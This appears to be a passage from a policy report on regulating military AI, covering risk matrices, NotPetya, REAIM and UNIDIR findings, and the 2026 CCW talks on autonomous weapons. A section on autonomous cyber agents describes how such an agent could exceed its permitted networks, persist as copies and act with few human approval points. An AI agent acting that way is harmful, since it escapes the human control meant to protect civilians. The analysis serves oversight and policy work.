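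The ratings also depend on how much the assessors know. Blanchard and colleagues propose grading the evidence as strong, medium or weak, based on the data, the assumptions and how far experts agree. In their example, a likelihood below 20 per cent that rests on weak evidence could count the same as one of 20 to 40 per cent that rests on strong evidence. Suppose the munition's makers have tested it only in northern Europe. The desert flight then moves one column to the right, and its rating rises from "negligible" to "high". The city flight also moves one column but stays "high", so the two uses now have the same rating.

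The method therefore distinguishes least between uses when a weapon is new, which is when governments most need the distinction. The adjustment does have one benefit, which is that an army wanting the lower desert rating has to test the munition in a desert.

Systems that can do many jobs are also harder to assess. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), a related framework for civilian AI, would have assessors start from a general scenario such as policing and work down to specific ones such as face recognition. A general-purpose model has many more scenarios to assess than a single-purpose system. Under this approach, assessors could not give a language model like Claude a single military rating. They would have to rate its use in drafting supply orders separately from its use in ranking targets.

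### How much risk is acceptable

A "high" rating does not settle whether an army should use the munition, because a community may accept a high risk for a large benefit. Blanchard and colleagues suggest measuring this tolerance with a formula from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

- **I** is how seriously the weapon interferes with a protected principle, such as distinction. It depends largely on the risk rating.
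- **Wx** is the importance that the community attaches to this principle in the abstract.
- **C** is how important it is, in the case at hand, to satisfy the competing interest that the weapon serves, such as national security.
- **Wy** is the abstract importance of that interest.
- **W** is the result. Above 1, the principle prevails and the community should not tolerate the use. Below 1, the competing interest prevails.

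Blanchard and colleagues mention 0, 2, 4 and 16 as a possible scale, but they do not assign values to real principles because states have not agreed on any and any choice could look arbitrary. In this illustration, the city munition's "high" rating gives I a value of 4, and the community values civilian protection and national security equally, so Wx and Wy are both 4.

One state wants the munition for a raid on a distant militia that barely threatens it, so C is 2. W is (4 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 2, which under the formula means the state should not use the weapon. Another state has been invaded and may cease to exist, so C is 16. W is then (4 × 4) / (16 × 4) = 0.25, which supports using the same weapon over the same city. Raising I to 16, an "extreme" rating, would only bring the invaded state's W to 1, which is a tie.

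Humanitarian law does not relax its rules when a state's survival is threatened. Distinction applies in all circumstances, and only the military advantage of the particular attack counts towards proportionality. Both rules bind invader and defender equally. If a threat to survival could lower the standard, most governments at war would claim to face one, and nobody would have the authority to contradict them.

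Blanchard and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that the international community set the tolerance through a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. Such a forum could give civilian protection a value of 16 and national security a value of 2. W for the invaded state would then be (4 × 16) / (16 × 2) = 2, and the munition would be unacceptable even in a fight for survival. They also say that a low result never cancels the principle entirely, and that the community should draw its values from humanitarian law and just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how war may be fought.

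No such forum exists, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a global community that could legitimately decide. In 2019 the CCW's members affirmed the principle that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying these weapons, but they did not settle on a scale or a threshold. The talks in September 2026, which dropped predictability from the final report, suggest that they will not do so soon. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report, says that the two countries also had negotiators delete a requirement that systems operate "reliably" and one for a human to verify targets that AI had identified. If so, these governments are unlikely to accept a numerical threshold for reliability.

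### What the matrix gets wrong

The most obvious fault is the width of the left-hand column, where a 19 per cent chance of major harm counts as "low" risk and the same chance of serious harm as "negligible". Safety engineers use much finer bands. Slides from the US defence industry association NDIA reproduce an example from an older military standard in which anything above 10 per cent is "frequent", while "remote" means between one in a thousand and one in a million. Another NDIA presentation analyses the ways a gun might fire by accident and puts the probability at about one in 9,000, which is "remote" under the newer standard. The matrix above would place that gun in the same column as one with a one-in-six chance of firing by accident.

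Wide bands can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose serious harm means ten people injured and light harm means one. A 19 per cent chance of serious harm means an average of 1.9 people injured and is rated "negligible", while a 65 per cent chance of light harm means an average of 0.65 and is rated "high".

Risk analysts have long known about such reversals. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When severe harms are rare and mild ones common, as is usual in accidents, a matrix can do worse than chance. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 faults and recommends abandoning matrices for full quantitative estimates.

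Blanchard and colleagues concede much of this. They call their matrix a starting point and suggest replacing its boxes with continuous scales that show the range of uncertainty, or with "fuzzy" categories that overlap at the edges. That would probably fix the 20 per cent problem, as would adding a few columns at the low end, but neither change would make the numbers people enter more reliable.

Those numbers depend first on what the assessor counts as one event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that harm can be unlikely in a single use of an AI system but very likely over a year of use by many people. In the desert example, the likelihood of a wrong strike is 1 per cent for each civilian vehicle and 2 per cent for each flight, and both are rated "negligible". Over 100 flights, the likelihood is about 87 per cent and the rating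 is "extreme". The weapon, the place and the error rate are the same in each case, so an army that wanted approval would have a reason to count by the flight.

Gasiola and colleagues call this sort of choice "risk hacking" and think it likely whenever a system's makers or users also rate it. They warn that a company could collect little data and then report that it had observed no harm. If a manufacturer shows its munition 20 civilian vehicles and the munition ignores them all, the measured error rate is zero, but a true rate as high as 14 per cent would still be statistically plausible. A cautious regulator could use the upper figure. At that rate, a flight over the city that encountered 40 civilian vehicles would almost certainly lead to a wrong strike.

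Honest assessors can disagree too. Blanchard and colleagues accept that different bodies may rate similar uses differently, and that one body may change its ratings over time. Maathuis (2025), in *Risks and Control Measures for Building Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls for international cooperation on standard methods of assessment. Blanchard and colleagues say assessors should state openly what evidence supports each judgement. Such openness is good advice for civilian products, but armed forces keep most test results secret. Other states could treat unpublished evidence as weak and raise the risk rating. That would give a government some reason to publish, though it might prefer to accept the higher rating.

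Gasiola and colleagues read the EU AI Act as putting severity first. Regulators sort uses by how bad the harm could be, and only then estimate how likely it is. This approach would keep regulators from overlooking a catastrophic harm because it is unlikely, so it suits AI that might influence a nuclear launch. It helps less with ordinary weapons. Almost any armed system can kill people, so most would count as severe risks and regulators would still have to argue about likelihood.

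### Cyber operations and NotPetya

Blanchard and colleagues designed their method for weapons that use physical force. A munition explodes once and can harm only what lies within its range, but malicious software can copy itself, so the exposed population may include every computer in the world that runs the same vulnerable program.

On 27 June 2017, hackers hid destructive code in an update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The US and British governments later attributed the attack, known as NotPetya, to the Russian military. The code scrambled data on the computers it infected and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It also stole passwords from infected computers, so one unpatched computer could give it access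 to many patched ones.

NotPetya spread abroad through the networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. It disabled systems at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx, and also reached companies in Russia. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers did not need AI, so NotPetya is a useful test of the method on its own.

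The four determinants describe the case well. The hazard was code that destroyed data and spread by itself. Exposure began with M.E.Doc's customers and grew to include any Windows network connected to one of them. Late updates, shared administrator passwords and dependence on computers for everything from port gates to vaccine production made companies vulnerable. The main responses were backups and barriers between parts of a network, and Maersk was short of both. It recovered its central directory of users only because a power cut in Ghana had happened to disconnect one server before the code arrived.

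NotPetya was also a cascade, and its failures were not independent. If 1,000 munitions each have a separate 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about ten will. If 1,000 computers share a flaw that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting, usually none fail, but one time in 100 they all do. The average is ten in both cases, but an assessor who treated each computer as a separate case would miss the chance of a whole port or hospital system going down at once.

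However, wide exposure alone does not justify a high rating. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread to roughly 100,000 computers. Its designers, unlike NotPetya's, limited the hazard by making it do physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers.

The matrix's advance rating of NotPetya would have depended on whose losses the assessor counted. If the assessor had included harm to Ukrainian companies, major damage was close to certain and the rating would have been "extreme". But the attackers presumably saw that damage as the purpose of the operation. If they had assessed only the unintended spread abroad and thought it 10 per cent likely, the rating would have been "low", even with $10 billion at stake. An honest assessor would then have raised the rating to "high" by adjusting for weak evidence,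 since nobody outside the companies knew how their networks were connected. Because the attacker carries out the assessment, a common method would have to specify whose losses count.

The matrix is also too coarse for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have applied it to cyber attacks that use language models. An analyst describes a scenario, breaks it into measurable parts, and estimates the risk without AI. The analyst then picks indicators such as benchmark scores, uses them to estimate how much AI changes each part, and combines the results into an estimate such as "an X per cent chance of more than $Y in damage a year".

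Suppose the yearly chance of another $10 billion attack is 2 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it. The expected damage rises from $200 million to $300 million a year, but both cases fall in the left-hand column of the matrix, so the rating stays "low" and doesn't reflect the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues' method would show this effect, but its weak point is inferring the risk of real attacks from benchmark scores, because in real attacks defenders also use AI and attackers choose when to strike.

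An autonomous cyber agent could increase or reduce the exposure. It might check whose computer it had entered and withdraw if the computer belonged to a hospital, which NotPetya could not do. Or it might find a new way into each network it reached, so patching one flaw would protect very few people. An assessor would need evidence of how the particular agent behaves outside a test network, and an attacking state has strong reason to keep that evidence secret.

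Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to weapons that kill. The US Senate bill would exempt autonomous cyber capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature". Investigators have not confirmed any deaths from NotPetya, so a similar US cyberweapon might well qualify for the exemption.

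## What a risk-based regime would require states to do

Once assessors have rated a military AI system, the government needs to know which tests the rating requires, who must approve the system, what records to keep and when to stop using it. Shanahan's five levels specify some of these requirements. The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), which worked under a mandate from the Dutch government, has produced a longer list. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that armed forces and their suppliers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first plans, because the soldier who uses it can do little about a design flaw.

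### Duties at each level

The Commission ranks military activities rather than systems, which are what Shanahan ranks. It scored each activity on four points: how much its AI differs from civilian AI, whether a failure could kill people or wreck infrastructure, how much the system depends on machine learning, and whether its errors would spread to other systems.

| Shanahan's level | What Shanahan would require | The Commission's priority for the nearest activity |
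|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons with excessive risk | No use, and perhaps no development | For nuclear weapons, a binding agreement that humans authorise any use |
| 2. High-risk weapons | Rigorous testing of the AI, the weapon and connected networks; the strictest safeguards | Highest |
| 3. Medium-risk weapons | Equally rigorous testing; less strict safeguards | Highest |
| 4. Critical decision support | Thorough testing, including for bias; possibly a higher tolerance for risk | Highest (command and intelligence) |
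| 5. Non-critical decision support | Sufficient testing | Low (personnel) |
| No clear level | Nothing specific | Highest (offensive cyber operations) |

The two rankings differ most on targeting software. Shanahan first asks whether a system is a weapon, and so ranks software that only advises below every weapon. The Commission gives such software the same priority as weapons, partly because the software's mistakes carry over into everything that relies on it. The Minab strike supports the Commission's view, since one outdated entry was enough to direct missiles at a school.

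Some duties become stricter as the risk rises. The Commission wants risk assessments to be as deep as the level of concern warrants, and systems that keep learning in use to be tested more often. Riskier systems can also require approval from more senior people. US policy requires Pentagon leaders to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and Shanahan recalls that some sensitive weapons, autonomous or not, needed the president's approval.

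When US commanders consider deploying a system, they also weigh "risk to mission" (the risk that the operation fails) and "risk to force" (the risk to their own and allied troops). Neither category includes the risk to foreign civilians, which lawyers consider separately. A common regime would need to add this risk to the commander's assessment.

Other duties should be the same at every risk level. Record-keeping is the clearest example, because some risk ratings will be wrong and governments will often need the records to find out which ones.

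### From design to disposal

Safeguards begin with design limits. Engineers can confine a weapon to a set area, keep it away from hospitals and make it shut down safely if something goes wrong. They can also design decision-support software to flag choices where no option is clearly better, so that a person has to decide. The Commission lists several such techniques, but most come from academic research, and they have little record in combat.

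The Commission's standard for testing is that commanders should have as much reason to trust an AI system as a comparable system without AI. To meet it, states would have to test systems before fielding them and again after significant updates. *Pathways to Action*, the document REAIM produced at its February 2026 summit, would also have states link each system to the specific uses they have tested it for. An army that had tested a drone only over desert would then need to test it again before flying it over a city.

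Legal review would start earlier and last longer. The Commission thinks Article 36 reviews alone may not be enough, because companies now do so much of the development. It recommends a broader assessment before deployment and legal audits afterwards.

A government buying a system has the most influence over the supplier before signing the contract. It can ask for training data and test results, require notice of any weakness the supplier finds later, and settle who pays if the system causes damage. The Commission would also have governments require suppliers to show early on how they have reduced the risks.

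Operators need to learn when a system is likely to fail. *Pathways to Action* calls for them to have time to become familiar with a system before using it in operations, and the Commission adds training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought. It also suggests "human readiness levels", a scale for judging whether people are ready to use a system, like the one engineers use for the technology.

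How much a person must do while the system is running would depend on the circumstances. REAIM's document mentions the function, the risks and benefits, and the operator's fatigue. Higher risk would presumably mean more time for each decision, but neither REAIM nor the Commission gives a number.

Operators would report malfunctions, misuse and enemy interference, and investigators would work from logs that record the software version, the data, the outputs and when a person intervened. The Commission also wants armed forces to decide in advance what makes a system fit for its purpose, so that they know when to withdraw it. After withdrawing a system, they would wipe its data, dismantle the hardware and decide whether to reuse any parts.

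### What officials chose with two months to buy

Officials in a hurry might not insist on all of this. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes an exercise that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran at five regional meetings in 2025. Participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems: equipment for disrupting enemy signals, a swarm of surveillance drones, and decision-support software for commanders. For each system, each participant voted for three of ten safeguards. The table gives the percentage of votes for six of the safeguards, as a range from the lowest region to the highest.

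| Safeguard | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat legal reviews | 3–23.3 | 6.5–25 | 16.1–18.5 |
| Repeat performance reviews | 12.6–20.8 | 15.6–18.5 | 8.8–16.1 |
| Supplier's duty to keep the system reliable | 13.3–29.2 | 12.5–23.9 | 7.4–20.9 |
| Access to training data and test records | 0–20.7 | 9.4–18.2 | 3.2–17.1 |
| Independent outside review | 0–13.3 | 0–4.5 | 1.1–16.1 |
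| Buyer's control of decommissioning | 0–2.2 | 3–6.5 | 0–4.4 |

About half the participants in every region chose legal reviews of decision-support software as one of their three safeguards, which gave these reviews 16 to 18.5 per cent of the votes. Participants said that this software could affect how commanders apply the law and could directly harm civilians. The regions agreed far less about legal reviews of the other two systems.

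Independent review got little support outside Europe and the Americas, and participants worried about confidentiality. Some suggested vetting the reviewer or assigning the review to parliament or another part of government. These arrangements might protect secrets, but a rival state would have little reason to trust the result. They would also leave room for what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking, since the government would still be reviewing its own work.

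Many participants also asked for complete control of maintenance after the sale, though most of them then admitted that they lacked the people to do it.

The groups were small, so the regional differences may not mean much. The published percentages for electronic warfare fit 24 votes from eight people in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 135 votes from 45 people in Africa. UNIDIR does not treat the results as regional positions. The agreement on legal review is the most persuasive finding because it appeared in every group.

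In a second part, participants reviewed an incident in which a system had worked as intended but still caused unintended harm, and considered a malfunction. The European and North American group skipped this part for lack of time. The other groups wanted to suspend the system at once and send in investigators to reconstruct the decisions and legal assessments, find any fault and check for interference. They would also inform the public and neighbouring states. They were less sure who should lead a joint investigation. Participants warned that buyers in the Global South may have no legal claim against a foreign supplier unless the contract makes the supplier liable after the sale.

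### The institutions that states would need

No international body has the job of assessing evidence about military AI. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, but it covers only non-military uses. The Commission supports a similar panel for military AI and proposes a network of experts to keep shared records of testing standards, national policies and the known risks of particular capabilities. Such a panel could compare how governments rate similar systems if they gave it their evidence. It would probably have to start with general questions, such as how often operators reject a system's advice, because armed forces would not hand over test results for their newest weapons.

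The Commission would have the network run an incident repository with common categories, so that armies could learn from each other's accidents. But a government that reports a fault also reveals a weakness to its enemies. Delayed or anonymous reports might help with minor malfunctions, but anonymity would be useless for an event as well known as the Minab strike.

For crises, the Commission proposes a binding AI incidents agreement, with some openness about military AI in peacetime. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents. The Commission credits that agreement's success to its narrow purpose of preventing an accidental clash from becoming a war neither side wanted. Unlike naval captains, who could usually see whose ship they had met, the victim of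 a cyber agent may not know which government to contact.

States with few experts would need help before they could meet the other duties. A right to inspect training data is of little use to a ministry where nobody can interpret the data. *Pathways to Action* backs regional centres of excellence and lists of contacts, and the Commission adds self-assessments that other states would review.

### A targeting system under these rules

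If a government wants to buy decision-support software similar to Maven, a cautious regime would apply the duties for high-risk weapons instead of the lighter ones for level 4, given the Commission's ranking.

The design rules would cover what the operator sees. Participants in the UNIDIR exercise wanted the screen to show whether civilians were present and how much harm a strike might do to them. They also wanted a definition of any "success rate" the software displayed. After Minab, regulators might also require the screen to show when someone last checked the site, and require the software to withhold any target whose record was too old.

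The tests would have to cover the software and its users together. Testers could plant outdated records in the database and count how many reached the final list. The regime could also require a legal review of all software at this level, which would settle whether a system that only recommends targets needs one.

Human control would be one of the more demanding duties. If a rule required someone to spend 30 minutes independently checking each target, the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day would require 170 hours of work daily, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have required at least 63 people. That seems manageable for the US military, although analysts with the right skills may be scarce. Checking all 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process in a day would take more than 300 people. The rule would therefore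 slow down the use of the software, and a commander fighting an equally strong enemy would have good reason to resist it.

Reporting duties might have helped most at Minab, where an analyst's observations never reached the targeting database. A duty to pass on such corrections, with a named person responsible for acting on them, would have given the military a chance to remove the school from its target list without slowing strikes.

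### Where a cyber agent escapes

An autonomous cyber agent is hard to classify even at the first step. Suppose a military intelligence service builds one that enters foreign networks, copies files and can disable the computers on command. While it copies files, it is not clearly a weapon, but it is not decision support either, because it acts by itself. Even if officials called it a weapon, they might rate its risk too low, because Shanahan's other criteria include whether a system is lethal and whether its effects are reversible. An agent that shuts down a power company's computers for a day could count as non-lethal and reversible, even if a hospital lost electricity.

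Legal review leaves a similar gap. It covers weapons and the means and methods of warfare, so a government could call the agent a spying tool and skip the review. The agent might then need only one new command to start destroying data, whereas a surveillance camera is harder to turn into a weapon.

The design limits would also need rewriting. Engineers could give the agent a list of permitted networks and an expiry date instead of a geographic boundary, and stop it from copying itself. These limits would reduce the danger, but a permitted network may belong to a contractor that also serves a hospital. Testers also cannot fully recreate the target's network, because part of the agent's task is to find out what is on it.

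Requiring a person to approve every step would remove most of an AI agent's speed. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, human operators intervened at only a few points. A useful rule would specify the points at which a person must approve the agent's next action, for example before it enters a new organisation's network or deletes anything. A general duty of human control would let each government choose those points.

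Once the operation has begun, the reporting duties conflict with secrecy, because a state cannot report an incident to an international repository while denying that the operation took place. Disposal is also harder, since copies of the agent may remain on other people's computers. Even unused tools can leak. NotPetya spread partly through an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and that unknown hackers had published.

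The Commission gave cyber operations the highest score on all four of its criteria, and its general duties on testing and records would apply to such an agent. By contrast, *Pathways to Action*, which some states endorsed, mentions cyber threats only as a danger to military AI systems, and UNIDIR did not include a cyber agent in its exercise. A regime that covered these agents would need a separate category for them, with risk levels based on what they can reach and change in a network as well as on whether they can kill.

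### How far states have accepted these duties

*Pathways to Action* contains 21 non-binding recommendations, often described as 20 principles. Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 endorsed it at first. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsements by late February, and the official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45. By the Commission's count, 58 states had endorsed the 2023 document and 63 the 2024 one.

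The United States and China both endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Ukraine, Britain, France and Pakistan are on the latest list of endorsers, but Russia and Israel are not. So several of the states with the most experience using AI in combat have not accepted even voluntary duties.

According to RSIS, the endorsing states also included only two of the Commission's five core recommendations in the text: grounding military AI in law and ethics, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible. They left out a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and an expert network.

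A government may withhold its endorsement for reasons other than rejecting the duties. States that had stayed out of the earlier documents gave Afina several. Some had no national AI policy yet, and some saw the text only when they arrived at the summit. Others preferred to negotiate at the UN. Several Latin American and Caribbean states feared that wording on nuclear weapons would make those weapons seem legitimate, and some wanted stronger measures to prevent risks.

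Critics of such texts object that "responsible AI" is too vague to bind anyone, and the wording supports their objection. States should "consider" risk assessments and take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". At UNIDIR's meetings, some governments thought responsible AI should mean preventing more lethal weapons, while others thought adopting AI was itself responsible. Officials were still asking whether pressing a button counts as human involvement. Under this wording, a government could spend 20 seconds approving each target and still claim to have complied.

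Shanahan answers a similar complaint about US policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He thinks critics overlook the law, testing rules, senior reviews and repeated risk assessments that accompany the phrase. Supporters of REAIM can also point to practical effects. Officials told Afina that its documents had informed national strategies and legal reviews, and many of the African strategies date from 2024 and 2025, when REAIM was holding consultations in Africa.

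These replies are convincing for governments that want to comply, because their lawyers and procurement officers can build on a general principle, but less so for a government that changes its mind. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* points out that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The United States had helped to lead the first two summits, but no other state could accuse it of breaking an agreement. A breach of a specific rule, such as a minimum time for checking each target or a maximum age for the records behind it, would be much harder to explain away, and fewer governments would sign up to such a rule for that reason.

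## The case for a binding treaty with prohibitions

The ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and dozens of states want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, partly because a government can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking any law. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

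Supporters of a binding treaty with prohibitions make a moral claim about machines, a technical claim about predictability, a legal claim about blame and a political claim about how armies behave under pressure.

### Machines that choose whom to kill

The best-known argument for a treaty is moral. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said, "We cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines," according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. In August 2026 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their appeal for a treaty. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, quotes his warning that the world was dangerously close to crossing a moral red line by letting machines target people autonomously.

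One objection is that a weapon decides nothing in the moral sense. A person chose to switch it on, and an artillery shell does not see its victims either. If the machine hits fewer civilians than frightened soldiers would, refusing to use it on principle means more civilians are killed. Russia's delegate made a similar argument at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, where its parties take stock of the treaty every five years. In the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says that these weapons have big advantages and could do less harm by the standards of humanitarian law.

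The ICRC's case against using autonomous weapons on people does not depend on moral intuition. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which someone could use such a weapon against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to detect in time that a soldier had surrendered or been wounded. If it kept firing, its users might violate the ban on denying quarter (refusing to let an enemy surrender). The ICRC also worries about use outside war. Police might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and criminals or terrorists might obtain them.

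This is a good answer for now, but it depends on what sensors can do. If software could reliably recognise surrender, much of the battlefield argument would no longer apply, and the case for prohibition would rest mostly on the moral claim.

The moral claim also fits the ICRC's own proposal badly. The ban would cover weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. But an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank also kills its crew, without anyone having chosen them. The ICRC would still allow this use because a tank is very likely to be a lawful target when the weapon strikes, whereas a person can stop being a lawful target at any moment. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on how reliable the legal judgement is, and it would still allow machines to take lives.

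### Weapons whose effects nobody can foresee

The ICRC wants to prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot know whether an attack is indiscriminate.

Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree. No gunner knows exactly where a shell will land, so a ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, and negotiators have not agreed on one.

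Supporters can reply that the law already requires judgements of degree. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive", yet commanders and courts have to apply the rule of proportionality. A better reply is that an army can limit the damage without knowing how often the weapon makes mistakes. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. If an army sends out ten munitions that can each strike once, they can make at most ten wrong strikes, whatever their error rate. If the army also confines them to a field with no civilians for an hour, the worst case is much less harmful.

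The ICRC would also restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A warship is very unlikely to become civilian before the weapon arrives, whereas a bus that has carried troops may be civilian again by then. Under this restriction, an army fighting militias that travel in pickup trucks, for example, could hardly use autonomous weapons at all.

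The objection still has some force, because someone must decide how small the area and how short the time must be. A commander could not have determined from the December draft whether the 2 per cent chance of a wrong strike in the earlier desert example was acceptable, or the 33 per cent chance over the city. In this respect the proposed ban is much like a risk assessment in which lawyers set the threshold.

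### Who answers for a wrong strike

The UN human rights office is among those worried about accountability, Anews reports. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or at least recklessness. An officer who switches on a weapon that later misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier may have had neither, and the same may be true of the programmers. In that case nobody would be guilty, even though the same strike would be a crime if a soldier knowingly carried it out.

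Opponents of a treaty can answer that states are already responsible for what their armed forces do with any weapon, and that courts can already try a reckless commander. Nobody at the talks has proposed holding the machine responsible. The December draft rules that out, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the wording. The Pentagon's unpublished findings on the Minab school strike suggest that human approval does not guarantee accountability either.

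Supporters are right that holding a state responsible does not put anyone on trial, and that a court can convict only a human who understood what the weapon might do. But this is a better argument for duties than for a ban. It supports training, controls that operators can understand, and investigations of suspected violations, all of which were in the December draft. It also supports traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a weapon struck what it did. Without it, investigators would struggle to connect a wrong strike to any person's decision. In September, Mexico's delegate regretted that the experts' final report was not stronger on traceability.

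### Why not a voluntary code?

The United States proposed in 2021 that the CCW's parties spend two years considering a code of conduct. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) records that the idea received little support. The organisation opposed voluntary measures because it thought they would allow widespread use of the weapons.

Events since then have mostly supported the campaigners' case. The United States endorsed the documents from the first two REAIM summits but not the one from the third, and the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams before the war on Iran.

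Binding rules can also fail, especially if the states with the weapons stay out, because the treaty would then mainly bind armies with little to give up. Singapore's delegate told the preparatory meeting that many would consider a binding treaty the "gold standard", but that it could hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and operating autonomous weapons.

Supporters think a treaty would still be useful. Austria's delegate said that states need legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand's delegate wanted common standards that last. A treaty might also influence states outside it by stigmatizing the weapons, as campaigners say earlier weapons bans did. India seems to take this possibility seriously, since its delegate asked negotiators to avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies".

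The human rights office expects armed groups and criminal organisations to gain easier access to weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Even if some military powers did not join, a treaty banning manufacture and transfer would also reduce the supply of these weapons, at least from countries that did. But diplomats have since cut the paragraph on manufacture and transfer from the text on which they hope to build a treaty.

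### Two tiers, and what military benefit can change

Most supporters favour a two-tier approach. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a first tier that prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In its description, the second tier puts limits and requirements on all others. Spain's delegate said in September that every delegation had come to accept this structure. Delegations still disagree about which weapons and uses belong in each tier.

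Like risk-based regulation, the approach applies stricter rules to more dangerous weapons. Shanahan's scale also begins with weapons that states should not use. Second-tier limits on area, duration and targets reduce the dangers that Blanchard and colleagues would assess as hazard and exposure, so a government could use their method to decide how strict the limits should be for a particular weapon.

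The two approaches treat military benefit differently. In the earlier example of Blanchard and colleagues' formula, an invaded state could use a munition that was off limits in a minor raid, because the threat to its survival counted in the weapon's favour. A first-tier ban applies regardless of military benefit, so if the treaty bans weapons that hunt people, an invaded state may not use them even if it is losing.

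A ban with no exception for national survival could do a country terrible harm, and supporters of a treaty ought to admit it. Their best defence is that almost every government at war would claim such an exception.

A ban adds protection only if it covers something that is now lawful. The first tier in the December draft mostly repeated existing bans on using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. The ICRC asked for a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, so that the text would not "merely restate" the law. Neither was among the elements the chair listed when he presented the adopted report.

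### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group dates its report to 4 September, although delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock so they could continue past the deadline. The table compares the result with the December draft, using what the chair, delegates and Human Rights Watch said about it.

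| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that "can identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention | Weapons "capable of" doing so, with a further sentence about a "specific group of targets" |
| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits their use | Does not recognise this prohibition, according to Brazil |
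| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with small exceptions for training and countermeasures | No such paragraph |
| Human involvement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures | "Control and human judgment", with less practical detail |
| Body of law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
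| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |

The definition is the most solid gain. States had argued for years about the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records the complaint that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not one of its characteristics. The chair kept the word. In September 2025 he first defined it as the capacity to kill a person, but the December draft says only that a weapon is not excluded just because it can be used without killing. Without that sentence, the owner of a munition like Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radars, could call it a weapon against equipment and claim that the rules did not apply.

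According to InfoCom's account of the definition, the argument over "identify" ended with all three verbs still in the text. A harder question was how much a human must choose before a weapon stops being autonomous. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explains that if officers find a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen a "specific group of targets" themselves, which implies that the weapon falls outside the definition. If they send a weapon to search for a class of targets, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to hit, the definition covers it.

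Because the definition depends on capability, it should also cover munitions that can switch between asking for approval and attacking without it. An army could not avoid the rules by saying its crews normally use the approval mode.

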